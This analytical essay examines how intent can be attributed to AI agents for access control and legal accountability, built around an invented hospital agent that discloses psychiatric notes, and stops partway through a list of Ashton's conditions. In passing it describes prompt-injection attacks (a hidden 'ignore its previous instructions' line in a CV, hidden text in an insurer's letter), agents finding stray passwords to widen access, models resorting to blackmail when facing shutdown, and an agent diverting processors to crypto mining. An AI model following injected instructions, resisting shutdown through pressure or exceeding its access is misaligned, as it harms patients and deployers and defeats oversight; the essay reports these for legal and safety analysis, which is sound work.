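# Attributing intent to AI agents for access control and legal accountability

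## Why an AI agent's intention matters for access and liability

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over several steps, with little or no human approval of each step. Attributing intent to an agent means holding that it took a step in order to bring about some result, rather than bringing it about by accident. This matters because rules on data access and liability were written with people in mind. Privacy rules often let an organisation use personal data only for certain purposes, and much of the law makes liability depend on what somebody meant to do. Agents now open records, place orders and send files, and there may be no human who had the purpose or intention that the rule refers to.

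In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent to settle disputed insurance claims. An insurer refuses to pay for a patient's knee operation, saying the hospital used the wrong billing code, and a billing clerk gives the claim to the agent. The agent opens the patient's full twenty-year medical record and sends a file to an outside company that checks billing codes for hospitals. The file contains the surgeon's notes, but also several pages about the patient's treatment for depression, which is unrelated to the claim. Nobody at the hospital approved either step or looked at the file before the agent sent it.

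Three questions arise:

1. Was the access for payment? Privacy rules allow the hospital to use records for that purpose, and the agent was working on a bill, but most of what it opened had no bearing on the bill.
2. Did the agent aim at disclosing the extra pages, or was the disclosure a side effect, something it caused while aiming at something else?
3. Who answers for the disclosure: the hospital, the developer that built the agent, or nobody?

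Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The hospital might owe the patient compensation even if nobody intended the disclosure, and an agent that opened the record only for payment might still have sent pages it should not have sent.

### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that predicts, piece by piece, the text that follows its input. The model only produces text, and other software turns some of that text into actions. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) groups what this software adds into planning, memory and tool use. Planning means splitting a large task into smaller ones. Memory is storage outside the model that the agent can search. Tools are connections to other programs, such as a search engine, an e-mail account or, in the hospital, the patient records system.

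OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes how the parts work together in a loop. The model receives a conversation, which is a list of messages, each labelled with its source: the user, a tool, the model itself, OpenAI or the business that built the application. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model writes a message marked as the end of its turn. In the hospital case, the model might request the claim in one pass, request the patient's record in the next, and write the message to the coding service in a later one. OpenAI warns that some tool calls, such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to undo.

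Afterwards, the hospital may have a log of which tools the agent used, when, and on what. The log may identify the wrong actor, because people often give agents their own passwords. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticises this habit because it leaves gaps in accountability. If the billing clerk shared a password with the agent, the log will show the clerk opening the record. The log may also lack the reasoning record, the text that the model wrote while working out what to do. OpenAI does not show this text to users or to the businesses that build on its models, except potentially in summary. A hospital could therefore have a complete list of the agent's actions but no record of how it arrived at them.

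### Where an aim could enter

If something in the system favoured sending the extra pages, it could have come from the developer, long before the hospital bought the system. Developers train a model by adjusting it over many examples and trial tasks. If thick files won more disputes in training, the model may have picked up a tendency to send everything. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways when the situation changes. Kolt cites a related warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that when an objective leaves out something people care about, the system may find a solution that pushes the omitted thing to an extreme. For example, an agent might be trained or told to settle claims quickly, with no mention of privacy.

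The cause could also be the system instructions, the standing text that the deployer places in front of every task. The hospital's might include a line such as "always attach full documentation", which someone wrote with surgical notes in mind. Or the cause could be the clerk's own request, since "Send them whatever they need" leaves a good deal to interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up a computer desktop and finds that it has deleted all the files, though nobody wanted them gone.

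The aim could also come from a stranger. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the system may follow it. In the hospital case, a letter from the insurer could include a line, in white type on a white page, that asks for the patient's complete history.

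Language models are vulnerable to injected instructions because of how they process text. A programmer can keep commands separate from data in a conventional database, which guarantees that nothing a visitor types into a form will run as a command. A language model only predicts what follows a run of text, without that separation. OpenAI's rules give no authority to instructions in tool results or quoted text unless someone with authority delegates it, but a model has to learn to follow that rule, and David C doubts that training or filtering will ever make models completely resistant to injected instructions. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", where a deputy is a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. David C therefore recommends using ordinary software to limit what the agent can do, on the assumption that some injected instructions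 will succeed.

Finally, the agent may have had no aim in sending the extra pages. The record system may export only whole records, or the model may have confused one document with another. OpenAI sensibly distinguishes pursuing the wrong objective from understanding the task but making a mistake in carrying it out. That distinction is hard to apply from outside, because all of these explanations could leave the same two entries in the hospital's log, one showing that the record was opened and one showing that the file was sent.

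### What access control checks

The hospital's computers will have checked whether the agent had permission to open the record, most likely by one of two methods that were in use long before AI agents.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), a NIST publication for US federal agencies, gives the example of a manager and an analyst, who can each reach a different set of files because an administrator has assigned them different roles. When someone makes a request, the system looks up their role and checks whether it permits that operation on that file. The method is easy to run centrally, but it handles conditions badly. If staff may see medical records only after recent privacy training, and only from certain locations, the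 administrator has to create a new role for each combination of conditions.

Attribute-based access control decides requests by applying a rule to many facts instead of checking a single role. Hu and colleagues define it as granting or denying a request based on attributes of the subject (whoever or whatever makes the request), attributes of the object (the thing requested), environmental conditions such as the time or the threat level, and a policy that combines them. In their example, the policy lets every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department view heart patients' records. A new nurse with the right attributes gets access without anyone rewriting the policy.

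A rule of this kind for the invented hospital might allow a read if the subject belongs to the claims department, the object is a medical record, and the patient has a disputed claim. The agent meets these conditions, but so would a claims clerk who opened the same record out of curiosity about a neighbour. The two requests have identical attributes and differ only in purpose, which the rule does not check. With human staff, roles probably limited the purposes of access indirectly, to some extent, because a person hired to process claims mostly opens records to do that and knows that snooping can get them fired. NIST's post gives reasons to expect roles to be less effective with agents, which may try several routes to a goal and, given broad access, use data or tools that nobody expected.

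Attribute-based policies can include purpose as another attribute. Hu and colleagues say that the policies are limited only by the language for writing them and the attributes available. The difficulty is finding a source for the attribute's value. A clock supplies the time and a personnel database supplies the department, but the purpose of a request has to be declared or inferred. A declared purpose also raises the question of who is declaring it and on whose behalf. The 2014 guide already allowed a program to be a subject, and assumed that every operation a computer performs is done for a person or organisation with the authority to perform it.

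### Why the law separates intended from accidental harm

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *The Common Law* (1881) that even a dog knows the difference between being tripped over and being kicked. Legal systems rely heavily on this distinction between accident and intent, for more than one reason.

The most familiar reason intention matters is blame. Someone who deliberately exposes a patient's treatment for depression has chosen to injure the patient, whereas someone who reveals it by stapling the wrong page to a letter has not, though the patient may suffer just as much. An intention to harm also helps other people predict what will happen next, because someone who aims at a result adapts to obstacles. If he finds a drawer locked, he looks for the key, while a careless clerk would stop there. Finally, if the law punished every accident as severely as an attack, people would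 avoid surgery, driving and much other useful work that always carries some risk.

Someone who fails to take reasonable care can owe compensation for accidental harm. Criminal law also recognises several degrees of fault between causing harm on purpose and causing it by bad luck.

When the actor is a program, these reasons may no longer support the same conclusion. Blame seems to require someone who could have chosen better, and whether an agent meets that condition is contested. Adapting to obstacles less obviously requires a mind. NIST's post warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still exploit a vulnerability, or find a stray password, to get more access. If the hospital blocked the agent's e-mail tool and the agent found another way to send the pages about depression, the hospital would have learned something important about how the agent responds to obstacles, whether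 or not the agent could be blamed.

### Whose aim

The hospital case involves at least three aims. The clerk, who is the user, wants to be finished with the claim. The hospital, as deployer, has declared that the agent's purpose is to settle disputed claims. The agent may have its own aim, meaning whatever result its steps are chosen to reach. If a planted instruction influenced the agent, the person who planted it had an aim too.

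AI companies make some of these distinctions themselves. Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave lists three kinds of "principal": Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. OpenAI notes that users' goals may not align with those of the business whose application they use. It also separates its own goal of benefiting humanity from its models' goals, and does not want the models to pursue that goal on their own initiative.

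The agent's aim is the hardest of the three to establish, because neither its instructions nor its results are enough to determine it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine and told it, among other things, to make a profit. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month with a loss. It may have been aiming at profit and been bad at business, or it may have been aiming, in those exchanges, to please whoever was asking. The instruction and the loss are compatible with either. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The vending machine experiment suggests that the purpose a machine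 acts on may also differ from the one people put into it.

Who is responsible for the result is a separate question. An employer can be liable for something an employee did against the employer's wishes. With AI agents, one company may train the model, another build the agent and a third deploy it. Gardhouse and colleagues use the phrase "many hands" to describe how responsibility fragments among them.

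Discussions of "agent intent" often shift from one of these aims to another. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, a blog post by a company that sells access-control software, is an example. It first describes intent as an individual's purpose behind an action, then asks what the agent intended and what the user intended the agent to do, and then defines intent as the specific thing the user asked for, translated into temporary permissions. In its main example, a user asks an agent to schedule a meeting, an injected instruction adds that it should send the company's customer contacts to an outside address, and the agent does both. The post concludes that the actions were permitted but not intended. That is right about sending the contacts if "intended" means intended by the user. But the agent may have selected that action in the same way as it selected scheduling the meeting, and a court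 interested in the agent's own aim would need to know whether it did.

The same ambiguity appears in a draft NIST paper released for public comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent might "convey the intent of its actions", and how to make sure that agents log "their actions and intent" in a form that nobody can secretly alter, but they do not say whose intent they mean. Suppose the hospital's log contained the line "intent: resolve disputed claim". If the software copied it from the clerk's request, it is evidence of what the clerk wanted. If it came from the hospital's settings, it records why the hospital deployed the agent. If the model wrote it, it is at least a statement about the agent, but an instruction hidden in the insurer's letter could have shaped it. Such a log would preserve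 the line equally well whichever source it came from.

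## Philosophical accounts of intention applied to AI agents

The hospital's log can record the agent's own intent only if the agent has one. That depends on what an intention is, which philosophers disagree about. Elizabeth Anscombe tied intention to the reasons a person can give for an act, Donald Davidson to the mental states that cause it, Michael Bratman to plans a person has settled on, and Daniel Dennett to what an observer can predict. Only Dennett had machines in mind, so applying the other accounts to the hospital's agent takes some interpretation.

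### Reasons and causes

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off a table and says "I was startled" has explained what happened but has not given a reason for doing it. The question does not apply if the honest answer is "I did not know I was doing that", but it does apply if the answer is "for no particular reason".

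An action usually has many true descriptions and may be intentional under only some of them. Anscombe's example is a man working a pump handle. He is moving his arm, pumping water, refilling a house's supply and, because the water contains poison, poisoning the people inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* adds that he may also be making a funny shadow on the rock behind him. Asking "Why?" repeatedly shows which descriptions are linked as means and ends. He moves his arm to pump, and pumps to refill the supply, but he does nothing for the sake of the shadow.

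Suppose someone asks the hospital's agent why it sent the pages about depression. The answer "I did not know they were in the file" would make the disclosure unintentional, even though the agent sent the file intentionally. "They show that the patient was fit for surgery" would make it intentional. "They were in the record, and my job was to send the record" is more difficult. Anscombe imagines the man at the pump giving a similar answer: he knew about the poison but didn't care about it and was only doing his job. That answer would not make the poisoning intentional, but the rest of his conduct has to fit it, because Anscombe did not think that people can settle what they intended just by saying so.

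When we repeatedly ask why an AI agent did something, the answers tend to end in an instruction. For example, an agent might send a file to have the codes checked, and have the codes checked because a clerk told it to deal with a claim. Anscombe thought that "because he told me to" can fall on an unclear boundary between a reason for acting and a mere mental cause, like being startled, and much of what agents do may fall there too.

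A language model can write a plausible answer to almost any "Why?", so the answer alone is weak evidence of intention. Anscombe also required what she called practical knowledge, meaning that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. She compared them to someone who directs a building project by giving orders, without seeing the site. If all goes well, the director knows what the builders are doing because he ordered it. An agent that answers from the plan it is carrying out is in a similar position, whereas one that infers from its log why it sent a file is more like an investigator.

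In Anscombe's example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes down butter for that purchase, the mistake is in the detective's list. Text that an AI agent writes about its work could either guide its actions, like the man's list, or record them, like the detective's. If the text is "attach the surgeon's notes" and the agent sends the whole patient record, the agent has failed to do what it intended only if the text was guiding it.

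None of this requires a private mental event at the moment of acting, and Anscombe denied that any such event makes an action intentional. She also allowed that animals have intentions, though they cannot answer questions. So even if an AI agent lacks consciousness, that would not obviously prevent it from having intentions.

In a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson argued that reasons cause the actions they explain, contrary to a common view at the time. A person can have a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason. For Davidson, the reason someone acted on is the one that caused the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two parts of such a reason as a favourable attitude towards actions with some feature and a belief that this action has that feature. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a guide to the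 1963 essay, discusses an example in which a man turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. He turned on the light intentionally, because he wanted light and believed that the switch would provide it, but he had no belief that this would alert a burglar.

To have sent the pages intentionally, the agent would need one internal state that favoured, for example, complete files, and another that represented these pages as helping to complete the file. Those states would also have to have caused the sending. A written explanation from the agent would not settle whether they did, because the words may have played no part in producing the act. If the agent never registered that the record contained psychiatric notes, it disclosed them unintentionally, much as a person who turns on a light may alert a burglar without knowing one is there.

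Davidson came to accept that a desire and a belief can cause an act without making it intentional. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a companion on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief cause the fall, but he does not drop his companion intentionally. The states have to cause the act in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is. He also held that we can attribute beliefs and desires to something only if its attitudes form a broadly rational pattern. So if engineers found a state inside the model that led to the disclosure, it would be good evidence of an intention, but they would also have to examine how it fitted with the rest of the agent's behavior.

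### Plans

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued that accounts of intention built only on desires and beliefs leave out planning. People decide in advance what to do, sometimes between options they find equally attractive, and the decision then guides what they do later. This makes intentions different from desires. A person can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is no time for both. Intending both would be irrational, because a person's plans should fit with one another and with their beliefs.

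Bratman argued that doing something intentionally requires intending to do something, but not always that very thing. He imagined a person playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both targets, but trying for both still makes sense because it improves his chance of hitting one. If he hits the left-hand target through skill, he hits it intentionally. But he did not intend to hit it, Bratman reasoned, because he would then equally have intended to hit the right-hand one, and he knew that he could not hit both.

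An agent that submits both a corrected bill and an appeal, knowing that the insurer will accept only one, is in a similar position. Its plan may not include everything it does intentionally. Bratman counted this as an advantage, because concerns about responsibility can then affect which actions people call intentional without distorting how they describe the person's state of mind.

Bratman (1987) distinguishes intended effects from merely expected ones. One bomber attacks a school to terrorise the enemy by killing children. Another attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the deaths. But suppose each considers moving some troops and realises this would prompt the enemy to evacuate the children. Only the bomber who intends the deaths has to reject the idea because it would spoil the plan.

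The hospital could ask a similar question about its agent. If the records system had a button for removing psychiatric notes, an agent that planned to disclose them would have a reason to avoid the button, while one that disclosed them as a side effect would not, unless using it took extra time.

To have intentions of Bratman's kind, an agent must settle on a plan, work out the missing steps, reject options that conflict with the plan, and try again when a step fails. The planning and memory components that Kolt describes make this possible, but a to-do list in a file does not prove that the agent is doing it. If the agent rewrites the list to match whatever it has just done, the list is only a record of its actions, like the detective's.

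### Prediction

Dennett held that an observer can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as having beliefs and goals and working out what it would rationally do. He called the last approach the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981) he argued that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, a reprint of his 1997 essay *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?*, applies this to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. Kasparov could see the purposes of its attack afterwards. Its designers wanted it to win, but they had not found the winning moves, and Dennett insists that Deep Blue itself beat Kasparov. Similarly, the hospital may want the claim settled while only the agent aims to send a particular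 file.

Dennett's account seems to attribute beliefs and desires to too many things. A thermostat apparently "wants" the room to be at twenty degrees and "believes" that it is colder, and the computer scientist John McCarthy said in 1979 that thermostats have beliefs. Dennett accepted thermostats as a limiting case, but the description adds very little, because anyone who knows how the switch works can already predict what it will do. He excluded lecterns, since treating a lectern as wanting to stay where it is predicts nothing new. *Real Patterns* (1991) made the standard more precise by counting a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. "She is trying to win" summarises a great many chess moves in a few words, though with some errors.

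By this standard, the two entries in the hospital's log are very weak evidence of an aim, because the rule "always send the whole record" predicts them just as well. Several hundred claims might provide stronger evidence. If the agent sent psychiatric notes only to insurers that tended to settle after seeing them, "it is trying to win disputes" would predict its behaviour better than the simple rule. The same disclosure could therefore count as aimless in one hospital and purposeful in another, depending on what else the agent did. Predictive gain also comes in degrees, and Dennett gives no threshold for a court that has to answer yes or no.

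### Borrowed aims

The philosopher John Searle thought that computers have no aims of their own. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), summarise his best-known thought experiment, in which an English speaker produces correct Chinese sentences by following written instructions, without understanding the sentences. Searle concluded in a 1980 paper that following rules for handling symbols is not understanding, and that a thinking machine would need the same causal powers as a brain. He also argued there that any meaning or aim a computer appears to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. Similarly, a shopping list is about butter only because a shopper uses it that way. If Searle is right, "settle the disputed claim" is the hospital's aim, not the agent's.

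Dennett replied that human aims are derived too, from natural selection. Another reply, closer to legal practice, is that the law already attributes aims to companies, which have no brains. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that a company can outlive all its members, own property that none of them owns, and stay politically neutral even when its members have strong political views. Courts can fine a company or break it up without assuming it has a unified mind.

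In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List treats companies and some AI systems as non-human agents that pursue goals. List tentatively accepts that both could be responsible for what they do under certain conditions. Earlier work by List and Philip Pettit showed why a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. The argument also applies to a hospital that has three agents vote on whether to send a page, which should go only if the insurer asked for it and the claim depends on it.

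| | Did the insurer ask for it? | Does the claim depend on it? | Send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the software counts the agents' votes on each of the two conditions and then applies the rule, it sends the page, even though two of the three agents would have withheld it. It would therefore be misleading to look for the decision inside any single agent.

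The comparison with companies shows that a legal system can attribute intent to something that has no mind of its own. It does not show that Searle was wrong about what machines have. When a court decides what a company intended, it can usually examine the thoughts of people in the company, whereas nobody in the hospital thought about the extra pages.

### Playing a part

Language models raise a problem that chess computers did not. The text they learn from includes people pursuing goals of every kind, so they can continue the words of a careful clerk or of a blackmailer. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), proposed treating a chatbot's apparent beliefs and aims as those of a character the model plays. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. The model may not have settled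 on an object, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different one that also fits the earlier answers.

*Goals Without Authors*, a blog post by the AI safety non-profit LawZero, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several companies' models control of a fictional firm's e-mail. The models resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown, but Claude stopped when the researchers told it to put ethical principles first.

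An aim that changes with instructions may still be an aim. A human clerk whose manager told him to put privacy first would also start leaving pages out. The case for attributing an aim would be weaker if the agent's behaviour changed with wording irrelevant to the task, e.g. if it sent the psychiatric notes when asked for the "medical record" but not when asked for the "patient file". Attributing an aim would then predict very little, and it would be hard to find a settled plan of the kind Bratman described.

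Some behaviour also fits badly with the idea that the prompt supplies the role. LawZero cites a December 2025 preprint in which researchers at Alibaba reported that one of their agents had connected to an outside address and diverted the company's processors to mining cryptocurrency. LawZero presents this as goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed. The model could have learned the role in training. But if a model plays the same role across many different prompts, calling it a role makes little difference to Dennett's test and does not reduce the harm to a company whose processors it diverts.

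### Which thing has the intention

"The agent" could refer to several things. The trained model is a large file of numbers that may serve thousands of customers at once and contains nothing about this patient. A session is one run of the model on one conversation, starting with the clerk's request. The whole software system combines the model with the hospital's instructions, the stored memory, the tools and the loop. Several agents may also share the work, as in the vote above.

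On Davidson's account, the intention is best attributed to the model as it runs in a particular session. The trained model could have a tendency to favour complete files, but the belief that these pages would complete this file can only arise in the session. The same is true on Anscombe's account, at least while the session lasts, because only there could the agent answer "Why?" from the plan it is carrying out. If the hospital asks a new session the next morning to explain the disclosure, that session has to work from the log, even if it writes "I sent the file because...".

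Bratman's account may favour attributing intentions to the whole system. An agent that works on a claim for several days can save its plan, end the session and start another that resumes the plan. The hospital could replace the model with a newer one halfway through, and the same plan would still limit what the system did.

Dennett's test allows more than one answer about which system has an aim. An engineer who compares fifty hospitals might find that the model sends too much at all of them, and attribute the aim to the model. Someone who watches three agents vote might find the group easier to predict than any of its members, and attribute the aim to the group.

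LawZero separates agency that engineers build into the software around a model, for instance with a loop that prompts it to keep acting until the task is done, from drives that the model picks up in training, and the difference matters for this choice. If the agent sent everything because the loop kept prompting it to finish the claim, a different model in the same loop might have done the same, so retraining the model would be the wrong remedy. If the cause was a strong tendency in the model, rewriting the hospital's instructions would not help either. Penalising a session that has already ended would also achieve nothing.

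### Whether agency is in the machine

Recent writers disagree about whether an AI agent's agency is a fact about the machine at all. Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, think that it is, and that it comes in degrees along several dimensions. They list seven capacities:

1. representing the environment and the available actions
2. having goals
3. assigning expected values to actions
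4. choosing between them
5. planning and monitoring progress
6. learning from results that differ from expectations
7. doing all this without outside control

A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of this. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a room's layout has some. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the vacuum cleaner is an agent of a limited kind, unlike a speck of dust blown around the same room by a draught.

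They say that people still set the main goals of most current AI agents, and that the agents choose only the sub-goals and the steps. In the hospital case, settling the claim would be the hospital's goal, and sending the full record would be the agent's sub-goal. They also think penalties could eventually make sense for AI agents, since losing resources or freedom of action can teach an agent something. For the near future, they would hold the producer or the user responsible.

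Timaite and Castelle, who draw on sociology and anthropology, regard agency as something that people attribute to one another while holding each other to account, rather than a property that a machine can have more or less of. Following the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, they say agency has two sides, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and that the agent has rights and duties to act and to give reasons. They compare six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s and find that only one includes any element of accountability.

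They also criticise deception experiments in which researchers tell a model that it wants to achieve something and then find it pursuing that aim, because the prompt already includes the agency that the experiment is meant to discover. They suspect a motive behind talk of increasingly independent agents, which may help companies avoid blame for their products. They doubt that blaming an agent achieves anything if the model cannot learn from the blame. They expect AI agency to become a coherent idea only when people or the law consistently hold such systems to account.

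Timaite and Castelle are right that nobody becomes answerable to a patient just by having certain capacities. Their argument is weaker when applied to aims. Whether the hospital's agent would work around a blocked e-mail tool does not depend on whether anyone regards it as an agent, and several of Chai and Railton's seven capacities help explain why it might. But Chai and Railton's case for penalties assumes that someone can find the agent that acted and that this agent will learn from the penalty. They admit that finding the agent is difficult, because one process may involve several agents and developers keep updating or replacing them.

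### Intention without blame

In his essay about HAL, Dennett distinguishes having an intention from deserving blame for it. HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of a spaceship's crew after learning that they may disconnect it. Murder requires mens rea, a guilty state of mind. Dennett points out that mens rea does not require emotion, since the law does not excuse cold-blooded killers. It does require states such as purpose and belief, and the chess computer Deep Blue already had simple versions of those. Dennett concludes that these are "not quite" enough for legal culpability.

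Deep Blue lacked what Dennett calls higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. It could not notice a theme in its own play, criticise it, and change how it played. Dennett considers this ability necessary for moral responsibility, which leaves open whether it is sufficient. The hospital's agent can do some of what Deep Blue could not. It might reread its message, write that the attachment contains more than the coding company needs, and remove the extra pages. But it might also write that criticism and send the pages anyway, in which case the criticism would not be controlling its actions.

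Something that meets this condition can still have an excuse. Dennett considers insanity, duress and brainwashing, and suggests that people who have been indoctrinated remain responsible if new evidence and arguments can still change their minds. Brainwashing is the closest of these to prompt injection. If a hidden line in the insurer's letter told the agent to send the patient's full history, the agent may have sent it on purpose, in Dennett's undemanding sense, even though a stranger gave it that purpose. But Dennett's brainwashed person has stopped responding to reasons, while the agent's weakness is that it responds too readily to anything that looks like an instruction.

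David Stork, who edited the book in which the essay first appeared, expects that for quite some time the guilty mind that matters most will be that of a person who misuses AI. If someone planted a line in the insurer's letter, that person would fit this description. If no one did, it is hard to say who would have the guilty mind, because the clerk and the hospital only wanted the bill paid.

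## Formal definitions of intention for algorithms

Both of Bratman's bombers expect the children to die, but only one needs the deaths for his plan to work. Computer scientists have tried to turn that difference into a calculation by asking what the agent would have reason to do if the result were guaranteed anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow without her, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

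*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) formalized this idea, and Ward and colleagues later revised the definition. In both versions, roughly, an agent intends a result if some other action would have served the agent at least as well as the one it took, had that result been guaranteed.

### Causal models and utility

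A causal model is a set of variables, with equations that give the value of some of them in terms of others. A simple model of the hospital case has three variables, each equal to 1 if the event in parentheses happens and 0 if it does not: *A* (the agent sends the file), *D* (the pages about depression reach the coding company) and *S* (the insurer settles the claim). Suppose the company needs those pages, perhaps because they show that the patient was fit for surgery. The pages arrive if and only if the agent sends the file, so *D* = *A*, and the insurer settles the claim if and only if the pages arrive, so *S* = *D*.

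The analyst guarantees a result by deleting its equation and fixing its value. With *D* fixed at 1 and *A* at 0, the company has the pages even though the agent never sent them, and the claim succeeds under the remaining equation.

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In this illustration, a settled claim adds 10 and sending the file subtracts 1, so the agent's utility is 10*S* − *A*, which gives no weight to the patient's privacy. An agent that is unsure what an action will lead to can average the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. This average is the action's expected utility, and both papers assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

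The model and the probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs. As on Davidson's account, the agent therefore cannot have intended to disclose notes it never registered, because its model has no variable for them.

### The definition

Let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of the action *a* that the agent took. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the agent intends to affect a result by doing *a* if the result belongs to some set of results *O* for which

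EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *O* fixed as it would be under *a*)

for at least one alternative action *b*, and if no smaller set taken from *O* also passes this test. The alternatives come from a list called the reference set, which the analyst chooses. In words, once the results in *O* are secure, the agent has no remaining reason to prefer what it did, and every result in *O* is needed to make that true.

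The definition uses sets of outcomes because an agent can act for more than one reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and that each death is worth 50 to him. If either victim were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Testing one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither. He would lose his reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths were guaranteed, so under the definition he intends both.

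Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a separate test for whether the agent intended the action itself. The agent must have had at least two options, and none of the others can have had a higher expected utility than the one it chose. They argue that Davidson's unnerved climber did not let go intentionally, because he had no alternative by the time he lost his grip. The test settles this case only because whoever builds the model decides when the climber's options ran out.

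The two papers differ over which value of a variable the agent intends. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner account for this with a second step, under which the agent intends the outcome with the highest expected utility among those it thinks its action could produce.

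Ward and colleagues object to the 2018 definition because the best outcome may be one the agent cannot influence. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos to maximise viewing time. Its best outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. Under the 2018 definition, it intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep. Ward and colleagues instead fix particular outcomes in particular circumstances, leaving out circumstances in which the algorithm's choice made no difference. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in their sense, its decision was a cause of that outcome according to the agent's own model. Their definition also applies to policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation, so it suits trained agents better than a test of single actions does.

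### Means and side effects in the hospital case

In the model above, the claim can't be settled without the psychiatric pages. In a second version, the company needs only the surgeon's notes, and the psychiatric pages happen to be in the same file. A new variable, *N*, represents the arrival of the surgeon's notes. Sending the file delivers both sets of pages, so *N* = *A* and *D* = *A*, but the claim now depends on the notes, so *S* = *N*. The agent's utility is still 10*S* − *A*, and its only alternative is not to send the file.

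| | Company needs the psychiatric pages | Pages are merely in the same file |
|---|---|---|
| Send the file | 9 | 9 |
| Do not send it | 0 | 0 |
| Do not send it, disclosure guaranteed | 10 | 0 |
| Do not send it, settlement guaranteed | 10 | 10 |

If the company needs the pages, guaranteeing their disclosure makes not sending the file worth 10, which is better than 9. The agent therefore intends the disclosure as a means to settling the claim. If the pages are just in the same file, guaranteeing their disclosure does not help settle the claim. Not sending the file is worth 0, so the agent still has just as much reason to send it, and the disclosure is a side effect.

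In the second version, guaranteeing both disclosure and settlement would also make not sending worth 10. But guaranteeing settlement alone has the same effect, and the definition requires that no smaller set pass the test, so disclosure is not in the set.

An agent can be to blame for a side effect it did not intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately from intention, by how much more likely an action made a bad result than an alternative would have, and they reduce the blame if the alternative was burdensome. In their example, someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. By their measure, that person is fully blameworthy for the one death without having intended it. The hospital's agent would be fully blameworthy for the disclosure in both versions, because not sending the file would have prevented it and taken no effort.

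### Direct, oblique and ulterior intent

The law can also treat a side effect as intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, derived definitions mainly from the criminal law of England and Wales, rather than from philosophy or psychology. Ashton hoped that developers who used them would have some chance of agreeing with a court about what their systems intended.

For Ashton, an agent directly intends a result of its action if it meets four conditions:

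1. It could have done something else.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. It foresees that the action could cause the result.
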